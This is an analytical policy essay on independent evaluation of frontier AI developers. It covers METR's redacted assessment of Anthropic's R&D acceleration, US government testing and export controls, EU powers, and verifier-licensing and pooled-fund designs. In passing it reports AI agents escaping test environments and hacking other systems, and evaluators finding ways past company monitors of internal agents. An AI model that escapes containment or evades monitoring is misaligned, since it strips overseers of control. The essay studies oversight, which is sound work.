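In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators. He said they should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence". Both phrases appear in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026).

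The promises were strong, but a company could allow evaluators to publish every finding and still remove the evidence behind it. It could also choose the evaluators, limit the questions they asked or end their access. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there were no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

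That announcement was about a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture but said that pooled or government funding would be better.

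Factories in Gujarat also chose and paid their own auditors, and the auditors reported most of them as just within the limit. Accenture may not do the same, since it has many other clients and a reputation to protect. But it also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, which gives it a reason beyond the evaluation fee to stay on good terms with a leading developer. In China, the prospect of further contracts seems to have been enough to make monitoring firms lenient.

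### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its largest piece of work at Anthropic, which began before the pledges, METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. If AI helps build better AI, progress could accelerate until neither the company nor anyone else has time to check whether new models are safe.

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, headcount, AI use and the computing power used to train models. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens (the units in which companies bill for AI use),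 which METR used mostly to analyse data.

The access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models itself, so it depended on Anthropic for accurate scores.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Not everyone on the team agreed, and METR would not have been surprised if the pace were close to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

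The main measurement used Anthropic's version of an index developed by the research group Epoch AI, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways to analyse the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
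| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Results also depend on which models go into the analysis and on assumptions about how hard the tasks are. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

The result is also sensitive to the earlier rate. Suppose the index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterwards, a ratio of 1.9. If the earlier rise was really 13 points a year, the ratio drops to about 1.5. This could partly explain the lower figure of 1.4, since METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low. METR's other explanation for that figure was that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

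METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If the speed of progress has doubled and the causes simply add up, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, but other causes were harder to rule out. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff gave a much higher average figure, saying that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the figure were accurate, research as a whole might not speed up as much, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for the model to train, and many experiments lead nowhere.

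These qualifications were easy to leave out. AP (2026) did not mention well-specified tasks when it reported, in a one-sentence summary, that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to more complex work.

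### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic had already answered a similar question in August, in a risk report with a public and a private version. In the public version, the company said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". News coverage repeated this, including Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), which reported that the company did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast.

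The private version was less certain. By Brinsa's account, its central estimate was just under two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from that version's numbers that one leading indicator pointed to a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

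The public sentence matched the central estimate but left out the uncertainty. If the central estimate was 1.95 and such estimates are typically off by about 20%, the chance that the true factor was above two would be about 45%. If the estimate was too high, as Anthropic suspected, and the best guess should have been 1.8, the chance would still be about 30%. Readers of the public report would probably have put it much lower.

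Anthropic was describing itself, so this distortion came from the report's own author. The omission may not have been deliberate, since people often drop qualifications when they shorten a document, but it did favour the company. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

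Anthropic did not use its redaction right to keep the private wording out of METR's publications, which is some evidence that it wasn't redacting simply to avoid embarrassment. But METR's correction came almost 12 weeks after the August report. If Anthropic was working twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, it would have made as much progress on them in that time as it previously made in almost half a year.

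### Low risk, but for what reason?

The August report also raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) from "very low" in February to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and worked only from the company's internal version of the report.

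Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk.

The reason affects how long the reassurance will last. Good safeguards might keep working for a while as the models improve, but if the models are safe only because their abilities are limited, every improvement makes them less safe. METR's other assessment found that the models were improving about twice as fast as before.

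Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. They couldn't show readers these examples, but they could report that the examples made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's two reviews of the August report covered misalignment and automated research. The disclosure that The Next Web considered most serious was in a different section. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic had run 133 million chats with contractors without the filters meant to stop its models from helping to make biological weapons. The company reported this failure itself, so it was not hiding all its bad news. But an outside review of selected sections offers little protection against problems elsewhere.

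### What Anthropic removed

In the November assessment, METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It listed the important gaps in a table, though it found some hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

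METR told readers that they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic told METR that it wanted to withhold confidential information that might help competitors progress faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, who oversees its policy on scaling AI safely, admitted on X that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, he defended them by saying that the details had commercial value and might help rivals speed up.

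This argument is serious and not only commercial, because if faster progress is dangerous, publishing the causes of Anthropic's acceleration could spread the danger. But it is also very broad. METR was trying to find out why Anthropic had sped up, and almost any good evidence about that would also help a rival speed up. A company could therefore remove nearly everything important on these grounds without acting in bad faith.

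Readers therefore can't infer much from a redaction alone. Suppose 20% of the items in a draft are damaging to the company, and it redacts them all. If it also redacts a tenth of the harmless items to protect trade secrets, about 71% of the redacted items are damaging (20 out of 28). If it redacts half of the harmless items, only a third are (20 out of 60). The more trade secrets a company has, the more easily it can hide bad news among them. METR's readers are better off because METR saw the redacted items and took them into account, but only if they trust METR.

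Looking at METR's work under different terms, a company's power over the text was a poor guide to how much it removed.

| METR's work in 2026 | Company's power over the text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI hacking incident, August | Redaction | No important removals beyond those that the investigators noted |
| Summary on Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Review and editing | METR approved the final text |
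| Review on misalignment, October | Veto and redaction | No redactions; METR made minor changes after feedback |
| Assessment of acceleration, November | Redaction of non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

Anthropic could have blocked the entire October review, yet it removed nothing. METR states that it did not change any of its conclusions while Anthropic was reviewing the text. Anthropic removed much more in November, probably because the October review criticised an argument, while the November report had to describe how Anthropic trains its models. Still, a veto can influence a report without being used, because evaluators may soften their draft to ensure it is published. Nobody outside METR can rule that out.

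Anthropic could limit what METR reported by stopping its checks as well as by redaction. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The episode resembles the bargain to stop monitoring in Bac and Kucuksenel's model, except that METR had not agreed to stop and told the public that the check had been dropped. Anthropic may have had an innocent reason for dropping it.

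### The dispute over publication

Reuters reported on 13 October, citing two people familiar with the private talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. Both people said the companies feared evaluators would take secrets to rivals. One said the measures under discussion included having company employees watch evaluators as they worked and barring evaluators from working at more than one company at a time.

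Both measures would make leaks less likely, but they could weaken the evaluation. Employees might speak less freely to an evaluator with a colleague in the room. Evaluators who can work at only one company at a time would find it harder to compare safety practices, and they would depend more on that company's goodwill. Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that companies' trade secrets can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions like those in November.

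Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic published its new approach in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It had started to give a METR team employee-like access, and METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic said it could not share everything with the public because some information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead see this information and share evidence and reasoned conclusions.

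Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The company kept the power to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. But Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave up its veto over publication. This was a real change from METR's misalignment review, which Anthropic could have blocked.

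These terms kept Amodei's promise if "key findings" means only conclusions, since METR could publish those. But if the phrase also covers the evidence others would need to test them, a company that redacts most of the best evidence has retained a good deal of editorial control.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI policy, said the agreements fell short of what the company had pledged in September.

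In September, before either company announced its terms, Cotra argued that outside investigators should work like scientists and publish as much of their evidence as they can, because it is too early to speak of "verifying" companies' safety claims. She thinks most of the claims are too vague to prove or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI will try to escape human control.

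In her view, this would help AI companies learn from one another, since they find it legally and socially difficult to share details in private. It would also let scientists outside the companies help set safety standards. These scientists stand to lose from a catastrophe but gain much less than company employees do from moving fast. Outsiders could also judge the evaluators, making it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

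Cotra accepts that some redactions are necessary. Her first reason partly supports the companies' caution, because details that would help a rival copy a safety method may appear alongside details that would help it build a stronger model. Her last reason is harder for them to answer, because a firm that sincerely wants independent evaluation should also want the public to be able to recognise a bad evaluator.

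For now, the companies and their evaluators settle all this by contract. The research organisation GovAI has set out design options for embedded assessment, and some US bills would have governments license private verifiers.

### Can METR check Anthropic?

The writer SE Gyges argues that METR cannot act as a check on Anthropic because its people have social ties to the company, its staff is small, and Anthropic can revoke METR's access. METR's disclosures are relevant to each of these separate problems.

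The social ties are the hardest to assess. AI evaluators and AI companies compete for some of the same people because they need many of the same skills. METR disclosed that one member of its November team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. The disclosure lets readers take the conflict into account, and the review offers some protection against a slanted analysis. Neither does much about the influence of friendship or the hope of a future job offer.

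The size of the staff limits what METR can look for. Two and a half people could interview about 15 employees and analyse the data Anthropic gave them, but they could not have searched the company for problems that nobody mentioned. Six people with internal access can do more, but they would still have to choose a few questions and would probably rely on employees to tell them where to look.

METR acknowledges in the November report that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It does not take payment from Anthropic, which removes the most obvious source of pressure, but it says on its home page that several companies have given it access and tokens for its evaluations, research and engineering. In Tirole's model, anything a supervisor values can serve as a bribe, and an organisation whose purpose is to examine the most advanced AI values access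 to it very highly.

METR can cite its published findings as evidence that it does not only want to please Anthropic. It called one of Anthropic's arguments inadequate, caught a miscounted survey answer, found ways past the company's monitors, questioned the company's wording on acceleration and reported that it had dropped a planned check.

But in all three of its 2026 reviews of sections of Anthropic's general risk reports, METR agreed that the risk was low or very low. A captured evaluator might also criticise a company's reasoning while endorsing its most important conclusion, but an honest one would have done the same if the risk really was low. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because no catastrophe has happened and they can't see much of the evidence. METR's behaviour would be more informative if it ever concluded that a model was too dangerous and the company disagreed.

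The strongest evidence for Gyges comes from METR's own Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. In it, METR admits that it left out some claims unflattering to companies and offered them the option to withdraw without METR announcing it. These concessions may have made companies more willing to join a voluntary pilot. Four took part, and the public learned more than it would have if they had all refused.

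The drawback is that readers can't tell what is missing. The report states that, apart from what it notes explicitly, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. That statement doesn't cover what METR itself decided to leave out. Silent withdrawal is worse in one respect, because a company that expected a bad result could leave and nobody would know it had taken part. By contrast, the gap was visible when the United States failed to publish an unemployment rate for October 2025.

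Someone also has to act on METR's findings, and someone has to check that this was done. METR and Redwood spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal agents and found vulnerabilities in the system as it stood on and before 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. If the fixes work, this is a good example of a company heeding a report, but without a second test, the public has only OpenAI's word that they do.

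A second evaluator could also test METR's work. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic is working with Accenture and the nonprofit SecureBio, and is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic could give one of them the same unredacted evidence that METR saw and ask it to repeat the analysis without seeing METR's estimate. The second team could publish its own estimate without the confidential evidence behind it. Agreement between the two estimates would be more convincing if Anthropic had not chosen and paid the second team too.

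## Government testers and licensed verifiers of AI

METR could work inside Anthropic and OpenAI only because the companies let it in. A government can pass a law that forces a company to submit a model for testing, and can keep the model off the market if the model fails. A testing body that reports to a government fits Tirole's three-party model better than METR does, because the recipient of its reports has power over the company.

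But governments have interests of their own. A government may keep a finding secret because its own hackers could use the model, rush a test to stay ahead of a rival country, or use a bad result to punish a company it dislikes. In the United States in 2026, outsiders often couldn't tell these motives from real concern about safety.

### The order of 2 June

The US government's main civilian tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It tests models that companies submit voluntarily. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. President Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

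The order gave several agencies 60 days to design a classified benchmark of hacking ability and a voluntary framework for early access. Models above a threshold on the benchmark would count as "covered frontier models", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models qualified. Under the framework, developers could give the government such a model up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom they would choose together with the government. The order says that it does not authorise a mandatory licence.

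The order doesn't mention CAISI and leaves the key decision to the NSA, which protects American computer systems but also breaks into foreign ones. For the NSA, a model that finds security flaws is both a danger to report and a tool it might want. The order calls for rules on how the government may use the models, but leaves the details to the framework.

Just Security, a law and policy website, points out that the president could not have required permits without statutory authority, and that courts would have blocked an attempt. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order nevertheless created a compulsory approval system in practice. There was some evidence for this view by the time the essay appeared on 26 June.

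### Nineteen days without Fable and Mythos

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw both models. It restored them on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article on the legal website Lawfare.

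The benchmark for identifying dangerous models was not due until August, so Commerce acted before the government had set a threshold. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls this "an arbitrary, post-hoc system". It also mentions a suspicion that officials were not very worried about the model and wanted to hurt a company they had been feuding with over military uses of its AI. The legal basis was also doubtful. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog finds export-control law a strained fit, partly because the administration had rescinded the rule that would have put model weights (the numbers in a trained model) on the control list.

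None of this proves bad faith. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* strongly criticizes the administration, but accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic itself has argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. But the officials who announced the danger were in a dispute with the company, and the public couldn't examine their evidence. Romans had a similar problem with Bibulus, an opponent of Caesar, because only he could say what he had seen in the sky.

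On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI may have agreed with the request, but it had also just seen what happened to Anthropic. In June, Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* had described a system of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

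A government with this much influence can ask for things that have nothing to do with safety. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that an administration can extract concessions from a company if it controls when the company can start earning money from a model. The left-leaning Center for American Progress gives two hypothetical examples. Officials could secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election but refuse it to the Democrats. They could also hold back one company's model but allow the release of a model from a rival that the president's family had invested in. Neither is known to have happened, but outsiders would have trouble finding out while the process is secret.

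### A framework the public can't read

The agencies' 60 days ended on 1 August. The White House said the framework was ready but would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished.

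The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the records in August and sued on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government quickly released 132 pages, but they contained very little, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the text of the framework, the list of trusted partners, the legal authority for the programme, and the terms for companies that join a related clearinghouse.

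On 30 October the government refused to release information on its AI testing framework, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the government withheld all 60 pages it had found, including a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government claimed three exemptions for that document, which cover classified information, material that other laws protect, and internal deliberation. The exemption for internal deliberation fits a draft better than a finished framework.

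Some of the secrecy is reasonable, because developers who knew the questions in the hacking benchmark could train a model to score just below the threshold, much as Gujarat's auditors recorded readings just below the legal limit. But Protect Democracy did not ask for the questions, and knowing which law authorises a test would not help a company cheat on it. Developers must also learn at least some of the terms to take part, so the secrecy mainly affects everyone else.

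The secrecy also makes suppression harder to notice, because there is no public release calendar like a statistical office's. According to Conner, it was still an open question in October which models the framework covers. The public can't tell that a result is missing unless it knows which models the government is supposed to test.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The main promises, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), were that each company would set up "robust internal controls", have an "independent external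 auditor" check whether those controls worked, and create a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports.

The auditor would therefore report to the company it was auditing, much as an Assyrian scholar reported to the king about the king. Directors may listen better than executives in a hurry to release a model, but they also answer to shareholders who profit from the release, and nobody outside the company can make them act.

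Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies are "going to be policing each other". Rivals can be good critics, as when two of Esarhaddon's scholars quickly told him that a colleague had not seen Venus. But those scholars could look at the sky themselves, whereas OpenAI can't look inside Anthropic, and Nvidia would be policing its own customers. The accord says that it may make sense to turn its steps into law "over time". Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States will stick to self-regulation for now.

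### Britain and the European Union

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also promotes the British technology industry. The institute tests models before release under agreements with their developers and has no legal power to demand access. The European Union's AI Office is part of the European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act and has much stronger powers than the institute.

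| Testing body | Who appoints its staff | Who decides what it publishes | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (United States) | Commerce Department | Commerce Department, within its agreements with developers | None of its own |
| AI Security Institute (Britain) | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | The institute and its department, within agreements with developers | None |
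| AI Office (European Union) | European Commission | European Commission, within confidentiality rules | Can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies |

The Commission has been able to use these powers on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion would risk a fine of up to €300 million, which may still be less than it would lose by delaying an important model for several months. The power to restrict sales is a stronger threat to such a company.

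These powers may not cover tests of AI agents. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. But The Next Web had reported in October that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission can demand answers about models on the market but not about the tests in which these agents escaped.

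Legal power is also different from skill. Adan and colleagues compared the roles of ten national and regional institutes in three joint testing exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models, and Britain's was one of the leaders. The paper gives the EU's AI Office as an example of a body that ran tests designed by others. The Office may be able to design good tests of its own, but a regulator that relies on other bodies' tests will miss the problems those tests miss.

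The British institute, by contrast, has experience but no right to access. Conner asks whether the American government's secret framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the institute could lose early access to American models even when their developers want to keep working with it.

### Laws on licensed verifiers

A licensed verifier, called an "independent verification organization" in US bills, is a private organisation that a government has approved to assess AI systems. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares the US laws and bills on such verifiers and auditors as of October 2026.

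| Law or bill | What developers must do | Who licenses | What it asks about independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, September 2026 | Nothing | Government Operations Agency | Applicants must demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods |
| Connecticut HB 5222, May 2026 | Nothing | Department of Consumer Protection, for up to five verifiers | Experts lead the verifiers, and the state sets the risk standards |
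| Illinois SB 315, July 2026 | Large frontier developers need a yearly audit from 2028 | No named body | Auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies |
| FRONTIER AI Act, a federal bill of July 2026 | Very large frontier developers would need an assessment every six months | Commerce Department | Depends largely on how Commerce grants licences |

California licenses verifiers but doesn't require developers to hire them, so a developer that expects a bad result can avoid the assessment. In Illinois, audits are mandatory but auditors don't need a license, and a developer may be able to look for a friendly one. If the developer also pays for the audit, "financially independent" can only mean something narrow, such as that the auditor owns none of the developer's shares.

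Under Connecticut's law, a verified company can get "evidentiary support" in civil lawsuits. This could attract companies that would otherwise not seek verification, but it also makes a lenient verifier more valuable to them.

The federal bill has both a mandate and a licence. But the Commerce Department, which ordered the export controls on Anthropic's models, would issue the licences. The bill also asks CAISI, another part of the department, to develop evaluation standards. Commerce would then have power over the companies, the verifiers and the standards the verifiers apply.

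Assessments also go out of date. Kalkar and colleagues note that leading developers release a model about every two months, and they argue that a finding should apply only to the version the verifier tested. At that pace, auditing a single model once a year would cover one release in six, and doing so every six months would cover one in three. An audit of the company's safety practices would stay current longer but provide less information about any one model.

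Another federal proposal, a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect verifiers from lawsuits except in cases of willful misconduct. Greece's chief statistician spent 15 years in legal trouble over an accurate figure, so an honest verifier could badly need this protection, but the draft would also protect a careless one. An Ohio bill would at least let the state revoke a licence if a verifier lost its independence or its methods became obsolete.

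A verifier's report also needs consequences. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill, offered to Congress by Anthropic, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an "imminent" risk of a catastrophe, such as an AI-enabled attack that could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. METR's October review of Anthropic would not have met this standard, because it criticised the company's evidence without finding that a catastrophe was imminent. A law like this would let a company carry on when nobody knows how to measure a risk.

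### Clients who choose their rater

Kalkar and colleagues use credit ratings to warn against letting developers choose their verifiers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid rating agencies to assess them. If one agency refused to give a security the top rating, AAA, the bank could go to another. Investors relied on the ratings, and when the housing market collapsed, many AAA securities lost much of their value.

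The US government officially approved these agencies. Its approval did not make them strict, and it probably made investors trust them more. California and Connecticut could repeat this mistake if they license verifiers but let companies choose among them.

Letting companies choose their verifiers causes trouble even if every verifier is honest. Suppose that 30 of every 100 models are unsafe, and that each verifier passes 20% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones. If a company has to accept the first verdict, six unsafe models and 63 safe ones pass, so about 9% of approved models are unsafe. If a company can instead try several verifiers, keep quiet about failures and publish the first pass, that share rises with each additional verifier, provided the verifiers make their mistakes independently.

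| Verifiers a company can try | Chance that an unsafe model gets a pass | Share of approved models that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 9% |
| 3 | 49% | 17% |
| 5 | 67% | 22% |

If each verifier independently passes an unsafe model with probability *e*, the chance of at least one pass from *n* verifiers is 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Connecticut's pilot allows at most five verifiers. A law could prevent companies from trying verifiers until one passes their model by making them disclose every assessment they start, including the ones they fail. Disclosure alone would not stop verifiers from becoming more lenient to win customers.

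The comparison is limited because rating agencies also used statistical models that greatly underestimated how many mortgages could fail at once. Assigning agencies to banks at random would not have corrected that error.

After the financial crisis, Congress considered taking the choice of rater away from banks. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study a system in which a board would assign the rating agencies, but the SEC never set up such a system.

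### A pooled fund, step by step

Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar system for AI, in which companies would pay for assessments but not choose the assessor. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI and could earn money from such a fund.

A legislature would first make companies pay fees in advance, with higher fees for larger and more complex assessments. The United States already has similar fees. Drug companies have paid for the government's reviews of new drugs since 1992, and listed companies help pay for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees their auditors.

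A fund administrator would hold the money and assign the work. It would be part of the body that licenses verifiers but have its own governance, in which companies and verifiers would have no role. A public body would approve its budget and fees, and independent auditors would check its accounts every year.

To bid for an assessment, a verifier would submit a plan stating the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence it needed. A committee whose members serve fixed terms would reject weak plans before comparing prices, so the cheapest bidder couldn't win with a poor test. The company could object to a verifier because of a documented conflict of interest or a lack of expertise, but it couldn't pick a replacement.

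The administrator would pay the verifier for completing each stage of the plan, with nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults. This removes two incentives to distort the findings, but it doesn't reward accuracy directly as the bonus in Gujarat did. A verifier can follow its plan perfectly and still be wrong. The licensing body would therefore review samples of each verifier's work, and good reviews would help the verifier win future assignments.

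The fund would also keep a protected reserve for repeat tests, retests after a company fixes a fault, and incident investigations. It would release this money when documented conditions were met, and neither the companies nor the original verifier could veto its use. Gujarat's regulator never started its promised on-site back-checks, possibly for lack of money, so it makes sense to set the money aside in advance.

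Kalkar and colleagues propose barring verifiers from selling advice or repairs to the companies they assess. The rule comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which prohibits financial auditors from selling certain other services to their clients. It would stop a verifier from softening a report to win a consulting contract. But the Chinese cities that seem to have bought lenient pollution readings mostly offered the monitoring firms more monitoring work. AI companies could do the same by hiring a verifier for extra, voluntary evaluations, so the ban would need to cover these too.

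Compulsory fees don't remove all of the payers' influence, either. Congress has to renew the drug fees every five years, and before each renewal the government negotiates targets with the industry, including review times for new drugs. The industry can use these negotiations to press for faster reviews, even though no single company can choose its reviewer.

Nobody has tried the whole design on AI. The trial in Gujarat is encouraging, but the organisers had many audit firms to choose from. Kalkar and colleagues accept that qualified AI evaluators are scarce and that many of them share social and professional networks with the developers' staff. A fund may therefore have few outsiders to assign.

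To counter close ties, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, suggest waiting periods for people who move in either direction between AI companies and auditors. They also describe four levels of audit, of which only the highest would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company. That level was not yet feasible in January 2026, so a company could still mislead verifiers, however well a fund chose them.

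### If the state captures the verifiers

The pooled fund protects verifiers from companies by making them depend on the licensing body instead. A verifier with five equal clients loses a fifth of its income if it offends one of them, but a verifier paid only from the fund loses all of its income if the licensing body revokes its licence. A government that wanted a friendly report on one company, or a damning report on another, would need to pressure only one office.

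Kalkar and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to insulate the licensing body from political shifts, and they note that it need not be part of the government. One of their examples is ABET, the nonprofit that accredits American engineering degrees. They also list evaluators' political and ideological conflicts as a problem that needs more research. But most of their specific safeguards are aimed at companies. For example, they say that companies and the original verifier can't veto a repeat test, but they don't say the same of the licensing body, which houses the fund.

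Their main model, the PCAOB, is not well insulated either. The SEC appoints its board and removed the chairman in 2021, a few months after a change of president. Fixed terms for the assignment committee would help only if the government respected them. The US commissioner of labor statistics was dismissed despite having a fixed term.

A lottery would be harder to manipulate than a committee. Suppose there are five qualified verifiers, one of them lenient, and a favoured company needs an assessment every six months. A fair lottery would send it to the lenient verifier four times in a row only once in 625 cases (0.2⁴). If the administrator published the assignments, anyone could see after two years that something was probably wrong. A committee could make the same four assignments and explain that this verifier had the most expertise. But choosing by expertise should produce better assessments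 when the committee is honest, so preventing manipulation conflicts with getting the best assessments. The administrator could reduce the conflict by drawing lots only among verifiers that meet a minimum standard of expertise.

A government that wants its AI industry to beat China's may also dislike a bad report as much as the company does. Under the proposal, the full findings go to the company and the licensing body, and to a regulator or court where necessary. The public gets a short statement of the scope, the overall result and the limitations. If the company and the licensing body both preferred silence, the verifier would be the only other party that knew what the full report contained, and it would depend on the licensing body for its next job. If the public statement had a fixed publication date, people could at least notice when it was missing.

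One defence against capture is to fund a reporting body through several sponsors with different interests. Kalkar and colleagues describe the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with money from both the US government and the motor industry. Separate committees oversee and review its research, independently of the sponsors and of each other. Neither sponsor can threaten to withdraw all of the funding, because each provides only part of it. Joint funding works best when the sponsors disagree, and it would offer much less protection if the government and the AI companies both wanted a reassuring result.

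Different governments can also check one another. If the Commerce Department pressed its verifiers to approve a model, the EU's AI Office or an auditor working under Illinois law could still assess the same model and disagree. Both would depend much less on Washington than a second federal office would. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would override some state laws on AI governance, which could remove part of this check.

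## Which design features address which failure

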